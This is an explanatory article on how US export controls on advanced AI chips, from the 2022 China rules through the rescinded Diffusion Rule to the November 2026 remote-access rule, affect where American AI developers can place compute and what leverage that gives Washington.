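# How US export controls on AI chips affect where American AI developers can build, and what leverage that gives Washington

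## What does it mean to relocate compute, and what does an export control do?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They rely on very large clusters of specialized chips, and the processing capacity of those clusters is called compute. The United States treats the most powerful of these chips as sensitive goods, and its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to almost all of them, including chips made in Taiwan that never enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these regulations. For some countries and some recipients, it requires an export license, which is government permission for a particular shipment and can come with conditions.

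The chip controls mainly target China, but they also cover chips that an American developer exports to its own data center in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, so the developer has to check what BIS allows. As of December 2026, an American company can often export these chips without a license. BIS rewrote the relevant rules in July and again in November, and accounts from 2025 describe a stricter regime.

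### Four kinds of relocation

People use "moving offshore" to describe at least four different things an AI company can do. A developer can build its next cluster abroad, with new chips that go straight to the foreign site while its American data centers keep running. It can take chips out of a working data center and ship them to another country. It can rent capacity in a foreign company's data center, without shipping any chips itself. Or it can move its headquarters, which may not involve moving any chips.

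Relocating compute usually means building the next cluster abroad rather than moving installed chips, mostly for reasons of engineering and cost. Chips age fast. By the measure that BIS uses, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips has nearly four times the computing power of an H100, which NVIDIA launched in 2022, and much of a growing developer's future capacity will therefore come from hardware it has not yet installed. Large clusters also need a lot of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts according to NVIDIA's datasheet, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* puts the newer chip at 1,400. A hundred thousand of the newer chips would draw 140 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and a developer that already has a site with that much power is unlikely to empty it. Switching a planned cluster from Texas to Abu Dhabi costs comparatively little.

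Shipping installed chips is possible but expensive, because the owner loses working time on them and needs an equally good building at the other end. BIS's Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, would have required certain pre-approved operators to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the regulations. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

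BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer that rents compute in a foreign data center is thus not exporting anything, and any license requirement falls on whoever shipped the chips there. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this position. It requires a license for chips when the shipper knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipment. The rule does not target American developers that rent compute, but the data centers they rent from now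 have to watch who their other customers are.

Moving a headquarters can matter even if no hardware moves, because parts of the EAR depend on who the recipient is as well as where the chips go. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes the strictest case, in which a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world. The November 2026 rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. A developer that moved its headquarters out of the United States could lose that exclusion.

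### What training and serving need from a site

The purpose of a cluster affects where a developer can put it. Training a large model takes weeks or months, during which thousands of chips work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results. Inside one rack of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 system, 72 chips share links with a combined capacity of 130 terabytes per second. Connections between distant buildings are far slower, so developers prefer to keep a training run on one campus, or on a few campuses with dedicated links. A training site needs a lot of steady power and room for many chips, but it can be far from people, even in a desert.

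Serving a model, i.e. answering users' requests once training is over, is easier to divide among sites than training is. Each request occupies a small part of a cluster for seconds or minutes, so an operator can spread the load over many medium-sized buildings. Sites close to users respond faster, and some customers, especially governments and banks, want their data to stay in their own country. A developer with no chips abroad would therefore lose some speed and some customers, but it could still sell to foreign users from the United States. According to Wiley, BIS has historically taken the view that no export occurs when a company hosts software on an American server and lets foreigners use it remotely, provided that they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology.

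Training and serving are less separate than they used to be. The same chips can do both, and in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the graded results, much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. That part resembles serving and tolerates distance better than the rest of training. But developers still have far fewer places to train models than to serve them, and losing a single large site abroad would probably hurt training more.

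### When American law covers a chip made in Taiwan

An export control can apply to an item only if the item falls under US jurisdiction. That is easy to establish for goods made in the United States, but harder for advanced AI chips because they are mostly made elsewhere. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for its own computing cluster, lists the chip's manufacturing process as 4N, which belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract maker of chips.

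BIS regulates such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain foreign goods that depend on US technology. The advanced computing version of the rule, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, covers a listed chip that is the direct product of specified technology or software subject to the EAR. It also covers a listed chip if the plant that made it, or any "major component" of that plant, is a direct product of specified US technology or software.

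The second route accounts for most of the rule's reach. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A machine qualifies whether an American or a foreign firm built it, as long as the machine itself derives from the specified US technology. A leading chip factory contains hundreds of machines, many of them from American suppliers, and one qualifying machine is enough. TSMC could take its chips outside the rule only by replacing every qualifying machine, which is not a realistic option for leading-edge production today.

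The second half of the rule concerns where the chip is going. In the November 2024 text, it covered a list of countries of concern, plus Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. The scope later became worldwide, and the November 2026 rule keeps it worldwide while rescinding most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A server full of H100s shipped from Taiwan to Norway is subject to the EAR, but whether anyone has to apply for a license depends on the steps that follow.

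### Measuring the chip

The exporter next has to classify the item, which means finding its entry on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090 or related entries. The test is mainly numerical. It rests on total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows, added up over all the processing units on a chip:

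TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The industry counts that calculation as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. NVIDIA already counts this way in its datasheets, so the reader can multiply the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits. The formula includes bit length because a chip can trade precision for speed. If it handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the product is the same for both, and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting one figure instead of the other.

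A chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The density test covers small but efficient chips that a buyer could install in larger numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest resulting TPP. It counts only the "dense" figures on a datasheet, which exclude sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation and that doubles the advertised speed of an H100.

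NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and notes that the figure without sparsity is half that, or 1,979 trillion.

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip's TPP is therefore about 3.3 times the threshold. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the dense speed halves and the bit length doubles. NVIDIA lists the Blackwell Ultra's dense speed as 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for a rack of 72 chips, which is 15,000 trillion per chip. Tom's Hardware reports the same speed for a single chip.

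15,000 × 4 = 60,000

That is 12.5 times the threshold. No chip a frontier developer would choose for a new training cluster is close to the exempt range.

TPP can also be added up across chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies once a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from the embargoed countries. About 760 H100s reach that threshold, as do 200 Blackwell Ultras, which fit into only three racks.

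### Destination, recipient and use

After classifying the item, the exporter checks its destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and a country can belong to several. Group A:5 contains close partners. D:1 lists countries of concern for national security, D:4 lists those of concern for missile technology, and D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Membership can change quickly. In July 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), BIS removed the United Arab Emirates from D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 and added it to A:5. The firm cautions that the change widened access to license exceptions for recipients that BIS approves by name, but did not abolish the underlying requirements. A rule can also name countries directly instead of relying on the groups, as the November 2026 rule does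 with its five countries.

BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* says a shipment may also need a license because of its end user or end use, even if the destination country alone would not require one. The Entity List, which names particular companies and institutions, and the test of where a company is headquartered can both impose a license requirement this way.

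If these checks show that a license is required, the exporter looks for a license exception, a standing permission that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. If none applies, the exporter applies to BIS, which can grant the license, grant it with conditions or refuse it. BIS publishes a review policy for each type of case, such as a presumption of denial, which means it will normally refuse, or case-by-case review, which leaves the outcome open.

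A rule in the Federal Register (2026) shows what conditions an export license can carry. In January, BIS moved certain exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 such as NVIDIA's H200. The seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the volume of that product that it ships to US customers for domestic use. Production for China may not take factory capacity away from chips for US users, and the recipient must screen out unauthorized remote users. Only the screening requirement concerns what happens to the chips in China, while the other two concern US supply, so a license can carry terms that reach well beyond the shipment itself. However, these terms bind the applicant, which may well be a chip seller or cloud company rather than the developer that uses the hardware.

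### After the chips arrive

Chips shipped with permission remain subject to US controls, which also cover later reexports and in-country transfers. An export in the ordinary sense is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport, under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as moving a cluster from Norway to the Emirates. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, which can happen without the chips being moved. A data center in Malaysia makes such a transfer if it sells its chips to a neighboring firm. According to Morrison Foerster, it also does so if it begins renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies after the chips have arrived, even if its operator had no part in the original purchase.

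BIS states in its guidance that US-origin goods stay under the EAR however often their owners resell or move them. The worldwide foreign direct product rule has much the same effect for chips from Taiwan. Violators risk civil penalties and the loss of their right to receive American exports. For a data center company that depends on NVIDIA, losing that right is arguably the worse threat.

A developer that puts a cluster abroad is still partly under Washington's authority, because the company is American and the chips remain under American export law. But it gains a choice of where to run its next model, which helps it in a negotiation. Suppose the government wanted a developer to accept outside testing before each release, or tighter security around its models, and the developer found the conditions too burdensome. If it could build its next cluster just as well in a country that required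 neither, it could refuse, or at least threaten to shift its investment. Economists call what a party can get without an agreement its outside option. Export controls can make the foreign site slower to build or unavailable, but a developer that is content to build in Texas never has to apply for a license. This leaves open whether limiting a company's ability to build abroad makes it easier for the government to impose conditions.

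## How did controls aimed at China come to bind American companies?

The chip controls began in October 2022 as a restriction on shipments to China. A year later BIS extended them to countries from which chips might be sent on to China, and in January 2025 it tried to limit the share of their compute that American companies could keep abroad. At each step BIS worried about diversion, meaning chips reaching a user or use that the US government would have refused. As it came to expect diversion in more places, its rules covered more ordinary buyers.

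### From Chinese buyers to third countries

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entries 3A090 and 4A090 to the Commerce Control List and required a license to ship the listed chips and computers to China or transfer them within the country. BIS said it would review most applications under a presumption of denial. It gave largely military reasons, citing China's use of advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems and improve the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited China's use of advanced computing for mass surveillance.

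BIS restricted the whole country because it doubted that exporters could tell civilian buyers from military ones. Beijing's strategy of military-civil fusion ties civilian industry to defense work, so a chip sold to an internet company could end up in a weapons laboratory. The rule applied to an American company only if it wanted advanced chips in China, and being American did not help it get them. BIS promised case-by-case review to American and allied companies that needed chipmaking equipment for their Chinese factories, but it offered nothing similar for AI chips.

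Within a year, BIS had found a gap in its controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a second rule under the same title, cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using such chips in data centers outside China. BIS responded by basing license requirements on where the buyer was based as well as where the chip was going. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo now needed a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS also required a license for shipments to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the partner groups A:5 or A:6. Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors* counted 24 countries on the list because of concerns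 about diversion and 22 because of an arms embargo.

JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* cited the United Arab Emirates, then in group D:4, as an example of a newly affected country. Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf monarchies were in the same group. Because the license requirement was based on destination, it applied no matter who owned the data center. From November 2023, an American cloud company therefore needed a license to put controlled AI chips in its own data center in Abu Dhabi.

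An American owner was unlikely to resell its chips to Beijing, but it could rent them to Chinese customers without a license. In the 2023 rule, BIS asked cloud companies to comment on further regulation, including a duty to identify their customers.

On paper the burden was moderate, because BIS generally presumed approval for countries outside the embargo unless the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country, and it set no ceiling on quantity. In October 2024 it also opened its validated end-user program to data centers, so operators that passed a security review could receive chips without a new license for each shipment. At the end of 2024 an American company could, in principle, put any amount of compute in the Gulf as long as BIS kept approving it.

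### A license requirement for the whole world

The Diffusion Rule changed this by regulating quantity. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that the earlier controls rested on a finding that military and intelligence services in countries of concern could use small numbers of chips. BIS had since studied the effects of very large numbers going to all other countries, and concluded that it needed to restrict exports large enough to train the most advanced models. It therefore required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions and quotas that, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI*, "meter access to computing power in most countries."

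Commentators sorted the result into three tiers of countries. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 close partners: ten European Union members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company based in any of these countries could receive unlimited chips there without a license if it certified, among other things, that it would not rent outsiders enough compute to train a frontier-scale model. For the bottom tier, made up of Macau and the countries under an arms embargo, there was "essentially no change from the status quo," according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

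All other countries were in the middle tier, including the Gulf states, India, Singapore, Malaysia, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. BIS offered several routes for shipping chips to these countries, each with its own limit. The table converts the limits into H100s, at 15,832 TPP per chip.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer and year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
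| Ordinary licenses for buyers based outside the top tier, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government signed an agreement with Washington | up to 1,580 million TPP | 100,000 |
| "National" validated end user, per company and country, by 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |
| "Universal" validated end user | a share of the company's own compute | no fixed number |

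BIS reserved universal status for companies from the top tier, and designed it for firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that build data centers all over the world. With a single approval, such a company could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return it accepted security requirements, reported its chips to BIS twice a year, and kept its compute within fixed geographic shares. The BIS text of these conditions confirms three limits for a company with its headquarters in the United States:

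- It could hold no more than 50 percent of its compute outside the United States.
- It could hold no more than 25 percent outside the top tier.
- It could hold no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the top tier.

The 50 percent limit applied only to American companies. A Japanese or French cloud company with the same status had to respect the other two limits but did not have to keep any minimum at home.

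An American company might have avoided the share limits by never applying for universal status. It could have built freely in the 18 partner countries, and in its explanation of the rule, BIS also promised companies from the top tier a presumption of approval for individual licenses elsewhere. But each application needed a firm purchase order and licenses would generally expire after a year, so this route would have been uncertain for a company planning several large sites.

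### One million chips

An approved American cloud company that owned one million Blackwell Ultra chips and no others would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put all of the other 500,000 in partner countries, or up to 250,000 of them in the middle tier. It could have put no more than 70,000 in any one middle-tier country, so it would have needed sites in at least four such countries to place the full 250,000.

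BIS measured the shares by total processing performance, not number of chips, so newer, more powerful chips used up the allowance faster. If the million chips had been H100s in Texas, the company could have added only about 19,900 Blackwell Ultras in the Emirates before reaching 7 percent, even counting the new chips in its total.

At 1,400 watts each, 70,000 Blackwell Ultras draw 98 megawatts. If about half of a site's power reaches the chips, and the rest goes to cooling, networking and the other parts of the servers, they would fill a site of roughly 200 megawatts. That is the size of the first phase of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and other partners announced in May 2025. The first phase alone would therefore bring the company in the example roughly to its limit. On the same assumption, the full gigawatt would hold about 357,000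 chips, and an American owner could have stayed under 7 percent only if it had about 5.1 million Blackwell Ultras, or equivalent compute, worldwide. Even a 500-megawatt site in the Gulf would have required about 2.6 million.

If one company had owned the whole cluster, Stargate UAE would have breached the rule at its full size of a gigawatt, whether that company was American or Emirati. A national validated end user could have held 5,064 million TPP in the country by 2027, or about 84,400 Blackwell Ultras, enough for a site of roughly 240 megawatts. BIS allowed several national validated end users in one country, each with its own quota, so the partners could have divided the gigawatt among five approved owners.

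BIS counted only the chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so a cluster that OpenAI rented from Oracle would have counted toward Oracle's cap. By renting from several cloud companies, a developer could have assembled more than 7 percent of its compute in one Gulf country without any company exceeding its cap.

It could have served users from there, but it probably could not have trained its next model. A separate condition prohibited validated end users from training a closed model with more than 10^26 operations, in whole or in part, outside the top tier without authorization from BIS. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, was allowed if it used no more than a quarter of the operations in the original training. The condition seems to have covered training by a cloud company's customers too, since it referred to training provided as a service.

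For training, this condition mattered more than the 7 percent cap. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that:

10^26 ÷ (70,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 3.6 million seconds

A company with a million H100s could have stayed within its 7 percent cap in one Gulf country and still had enough chips there to pass the training threshold in about 42 days. The caps limited how much a developer could depend on one country, but it was the training condition that would have kept frontier training in the United States and the 18 partner countries.

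### The case for the caps

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that it was "essential that we do not offshore this critical technology." It presented universal status as a way to let trusted companies expand quickly "while keeping frontier training at home." It added that the 7 percent share would probably still amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. For 7 percent to reach that number in one country, a company would need several million chips in total, far more than in the example above.

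BIS argued that exporting advanced models, or the means to produce them, carries some risk of theft even when the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally, and that the risk may be greatest for the largest and newest models. A trained model consists of numerical weights that a thief can copy and send anywhere at once, so a single breach could be irreversible. The rule therefore also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted models with published weights. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* called the controls on weights the first of their kind.

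BIS also wanted the biggest clusters and newest models to spread in stages, so that the government would have time to learn what risks each generation posed and develop safeguards before the technology was widespread. It therefore set the quotas for national validated end users to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need.

These arguments support the 25 and 7 percent limits better than the 50 percent one. BIS trusted Britain, Norway and Japan enough to let companies based there import unlimited chips, yet an approved American company could not have put 60 percent of its compute in those three countries. Fear of diversion to China explains little of that restriction. The 50 percent domestic minimum makes more sense as industrial policy, or as a way to keep most American compute where the US government has the most authority over it.

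Even so, BIS did not want to confine American companies to the United States. It wrote that they "may need to build large clusters" abroad to keep their lead. As a compromise, it limited the share of its chips that a company could hold abroad, so a company had to grow at home to keep expanding overseas. For every chip an approved company held in one middle-tier country, it needed about 13 of the same kind elsewhere.

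### What critics said

NVIDIA was the most prominent company to speak out against the rule, according to the research firm Kharon. It had a commercial interest, because quotas on its customers would limit its sales. But Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* also reported considerable pushback from American allies and AI companies, who argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and innovation.

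Cloud companies faced more than quotas. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* objected that they would have to monitor what customers did on clusters of ten thousand chips or more, to make sure nobody was training a frontier model for a Chinese company. It concluded that customer confidentiality would become "effectively illegal." That seems too strong, because the certification for the top tier concerned enough compute to train a model above 10^26 operations, and a cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents, and for how long, without reading the customer's data. SemiAnalysis' objection about corporate nationality was stronger. Volvo, which most people consider Swedish, would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

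Allies had reason to complain about the tiers. Poland and Portugal are members of both NATO and the European Union, but BIS put them in the middle tier with the Gulf states, and put Germany and Spain in the top tier. BIS said it had chosen top-tier countries that had measures against diversion and an environment in which companies would use AI to advance shared security interests. A government in the middle tier could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington, but the country would have stayed in that tier.

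The most serious strategic objection was that the rule could produce the outcome it was meant to prevent. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that countries planning to become AI hubs might turn to an alternative set of AI technologies, led by China and with more open-source development, if they were short of American chips. Defenders replied that the rule affected only a handful of countries, because most of the world's AI data centers were already in the United States and the top tier. Harithas answered that this understated the damage to Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026, and to India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates.

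Existing capacity is a poor guide to the effects of a rule whose quotas ran to 2027, and the countries Harithas named were planning to grow fastest. But the rule left them considerable room. Small orders needed no license, trusted local companies could apply for up to 320,000 H100s each, and anyone outside the embargoed countries could keep using American models over the internet. A country would have turned to China only if China could supply comparable chips in quantity, and it is uncertain how many it could have exported at the time. Because BIS never applied the quotas, nobody can check either prediction against what happened.

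Harithas' argument is strongest for governments that wanted to host frontier training, because a quota set 12 months behind the frontier ruled that out, however many chips it allowed.

### May 2025: BIS drops the caps

BIS had given companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, four months into the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it adopted much of the critics' case, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation," burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. BIS did not address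 the main argument for the 50 percent limit, which was that it would keep frontier training in the United States.

Despite its title, the announcement did not repeal the rule. BIS said it would publish a formal rescission and a replacement later, and Kessler told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the regulations themselves had not changed. More than a year later, in August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy still contained the 50 percent limit and the ban on frontier training outside the top tier. While the rule remained in the regulations, a company that planned to exceed the caps was relying on an instruction to officials, which an administration can withdraw much faster than it can write a new regulation.

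BIS published three guidance documents when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One covered the use of advanced chips to train AI models and warned of the consequences of letting Chinese developers train or run their models on American chips. Another described ways to keep chips from being diverted. The third covered China's own advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, and General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in items exported in violation of US rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that companies now had to investigate their customers more carefully, even as countries that had faced quotas became open to cooperation.

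Kessler's instruction covered only the Diffusion Rule, so the license requirements of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force. An American company still needed a license to send advanced chips to China, to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia, or to a Chinese-owned company anywhere. It could ship to its own data centers in Norway or Malaysia without a license. In the Gulf it would no longer face a 7 percent ceiling, but it had also lost the universal approval that would have let it build there without individual licenses. BIS again decided how much compute it could put in Abu Dhabi.

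## Where can an American developer send chips without a license today?

As of December 2026, an American developer can send advanced chips to its own data centers in most of the world without a license. It needs a license for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and for most countries that BIS lists as concerns for national security or missile technology, including Saudi Arabia. It does not need one for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, although most foreign buyers there now need one.

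The current law comes mainly from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments. Morrison Foerster says the comment period ends on January 19, 2027. The rule rarely mentions AI because BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI," a change that a footnote attributes to Executive Order 14434. "Advanced SI semiconductor" still refers to chips such as the H100 and Blackwell.

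For a chip in the strictest category, the shipper has to answer three questions:

1. Is the destination in country group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or is it one of the five countries that BIS named in November?
2. Does the recipient or its ultimate parent have its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country?
3. Will the data center supply more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies from Macau or D:5 countries?

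One "yes" is generally enough to require a license. Being American helps a company only with the five named countries.

### The destination

Until November, the written regulations were much stricter than what BIS enforced. eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* (2026), the government's online copy of the regulations as they stood in June, required a license to send the strongest chips "to or within any destination worldwide." BIS had stopped enforcing this requirement, which came from the Diffusion Rule, in May 2025. An American company could ship a large cluster to a middle-tier country such as Switzerland without a license, but only because BIS had chosen not to apply its own regulation. The November rule deleted the worldwide requirement, so the regulation itself now allows such shipments without a license.

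BIS went back to the older test based on country groups. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores the earlier license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The 2023 version of this test exempted countries that were also in partner group A:5 or A:6, such as Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6. In June the regulations still contained that exemption for a weaker category of chips, and BIS has presumably restored it for the strongest chips along with the rest of the test.

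Sending chips to Saudi Arabia requires a license because the country is in D:4 and in neither partner group. Norway and Japan are in A:5 and in none of the three D groups, so chips can go there without one. India, Switzerland and Poland also pass the destination test, as do countries such as Chile and Kenya, which BIS has put in neither the partner groups nor the three D groups. The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement that lets its government and certain named companies receive advanced chips there without a license.

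### Five countries by name

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil would all have passed the older test, and Singapore is even in partner group A:6. BIS named them anyway because it thought chips sent there were too likely to be diverted to the wrong users. It called that risk "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" a few pages later.

The reason for restricting the four Southeast Asian countries is fairly clear. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the restrictions as an attempt to close a loophole used by Chinese firms. Brazil is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS never gives its reason, and suggests that the likeliest one is a data center planned by TikTok and under construction in the port of Pecém.

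The new requirement does not apply to chips going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. A Malaysian subsidiary of an American developer is therefore exempt. A joint venture with a local partner is harder to classify, particularly if neither side controls it, and many large projects abroad are joint ventures.

The exclusion is conditional on reporting the shipment, and Morrison Foerster says that duty falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. If a developer buys servers for a site in Johor, the manufacturer would normally report the shipment, unless the developer ships them itself and so has to report it. BIS learns from the reports how much compute American companies are putting in the five countries, but has no opportunity to refuse. A company that fails to report risks having made an unlicensed export.

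BIS set no limit on how many chips an American company can send under the exclusion. A developer could put 100,000 Blackwell Ultras in Malaysia and only have to report them, but would need a license to put a single rack in Saudi Arabia. This is odd if diversion is the main concern, since BIS has just declared Malaysia unusually risky. It is probably because BIS wrote the two requirements at different times and for different purposes. In the five countries, BIS worries about who owns the chips, and it trusts American owners, whereas the D:4 test dates from 2023 and applies to everybody.

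The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status under the export rules. An American company might keep its access if its host country joined the list, but the rule's summary provides the US exclusion only for "these five countries." A developer choosing a site that will take three years to build therefore risks a change in the host country's status before the chips arrive.

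### The recipient's headquarters

A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country needs a license for advanced chips wherever it installs them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 countries in D:5 in early 2025. China is the one that matters for large data centers, and US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

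BIS introduced this requirement on November 17, 2023, but in 2025 it became unclear whether it still applied. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the requirement was originally separate in the regulations, but the Diffusion Rule moved the part about the strongest chips into its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, exporters could reasonably wonder whether it had suspended the 2023 requirement too. If so, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could have bought H100s without a license.

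BIS confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026, that it still enforced the 2023 requirement. The requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not cover it. CM Trade Law (2026), a blog by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, advised exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers. BIS also said that, "until further notice," bona fide data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips because of the guidance. BIS probably suspected that some Chinese-owned sites had already received chips during the year of confusion.

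An American developer that buys chips for itself passes this test automatically. If it rents them, the owner may fail the test, because a company with a Norwegian name and offices in Oslo may have a Chinese parent. That owner would need a license even in Norway, and even if the American developer were its only customer.

### The data center's other customers

Under a new test in § 744.24 of the EAR, a shipper needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center outside the United States that will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a shipper cannot avoid the requirement by not asking who will use the data center.

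The new restrictions cover any foreign data center that serves companies from countries under U.S. arms embargoes. Some press reports got this wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that the restrictions cover data centers "in countries under U.S. arms embargoes." A Norwegian operator relying on that account would conclude that the rule did not affect it, even if half its customers were Chinese.

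The threshold, about 760 H100s or 200 Blackwell Ultras, is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. In a data center with 100,000 Blackwell Ultras, 200 chips are 0.2 percent of the total. If 760 H100s ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule restricted frontier training abroad, would take them more than ten years:

10^26 ÷ (760 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 332 million seconds

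The threshold therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model on the compute they rent. BIS may have intended this, since it says it is concerned about Chinese companies running advanced models as well as training them, and about military and intelligence uses such as cyber-espionage.

Suppose an American developer rents 99,000 of the 100,000 chips in a foreign company's data center, and a Chinese robotics firm rents another 500. The Chinese firm has 30 million TPP, well over the threshold. As BIS's explanation is worded, the license requirement then covers all chips destined for the data center, including those meant for the American developer. When the data center's owner orders more chips for the developer, the seller needs a license, which BIS decides on case by case. The developer's expansion therefore depends on how BIS views another tenant, which the developer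 may not even know about.

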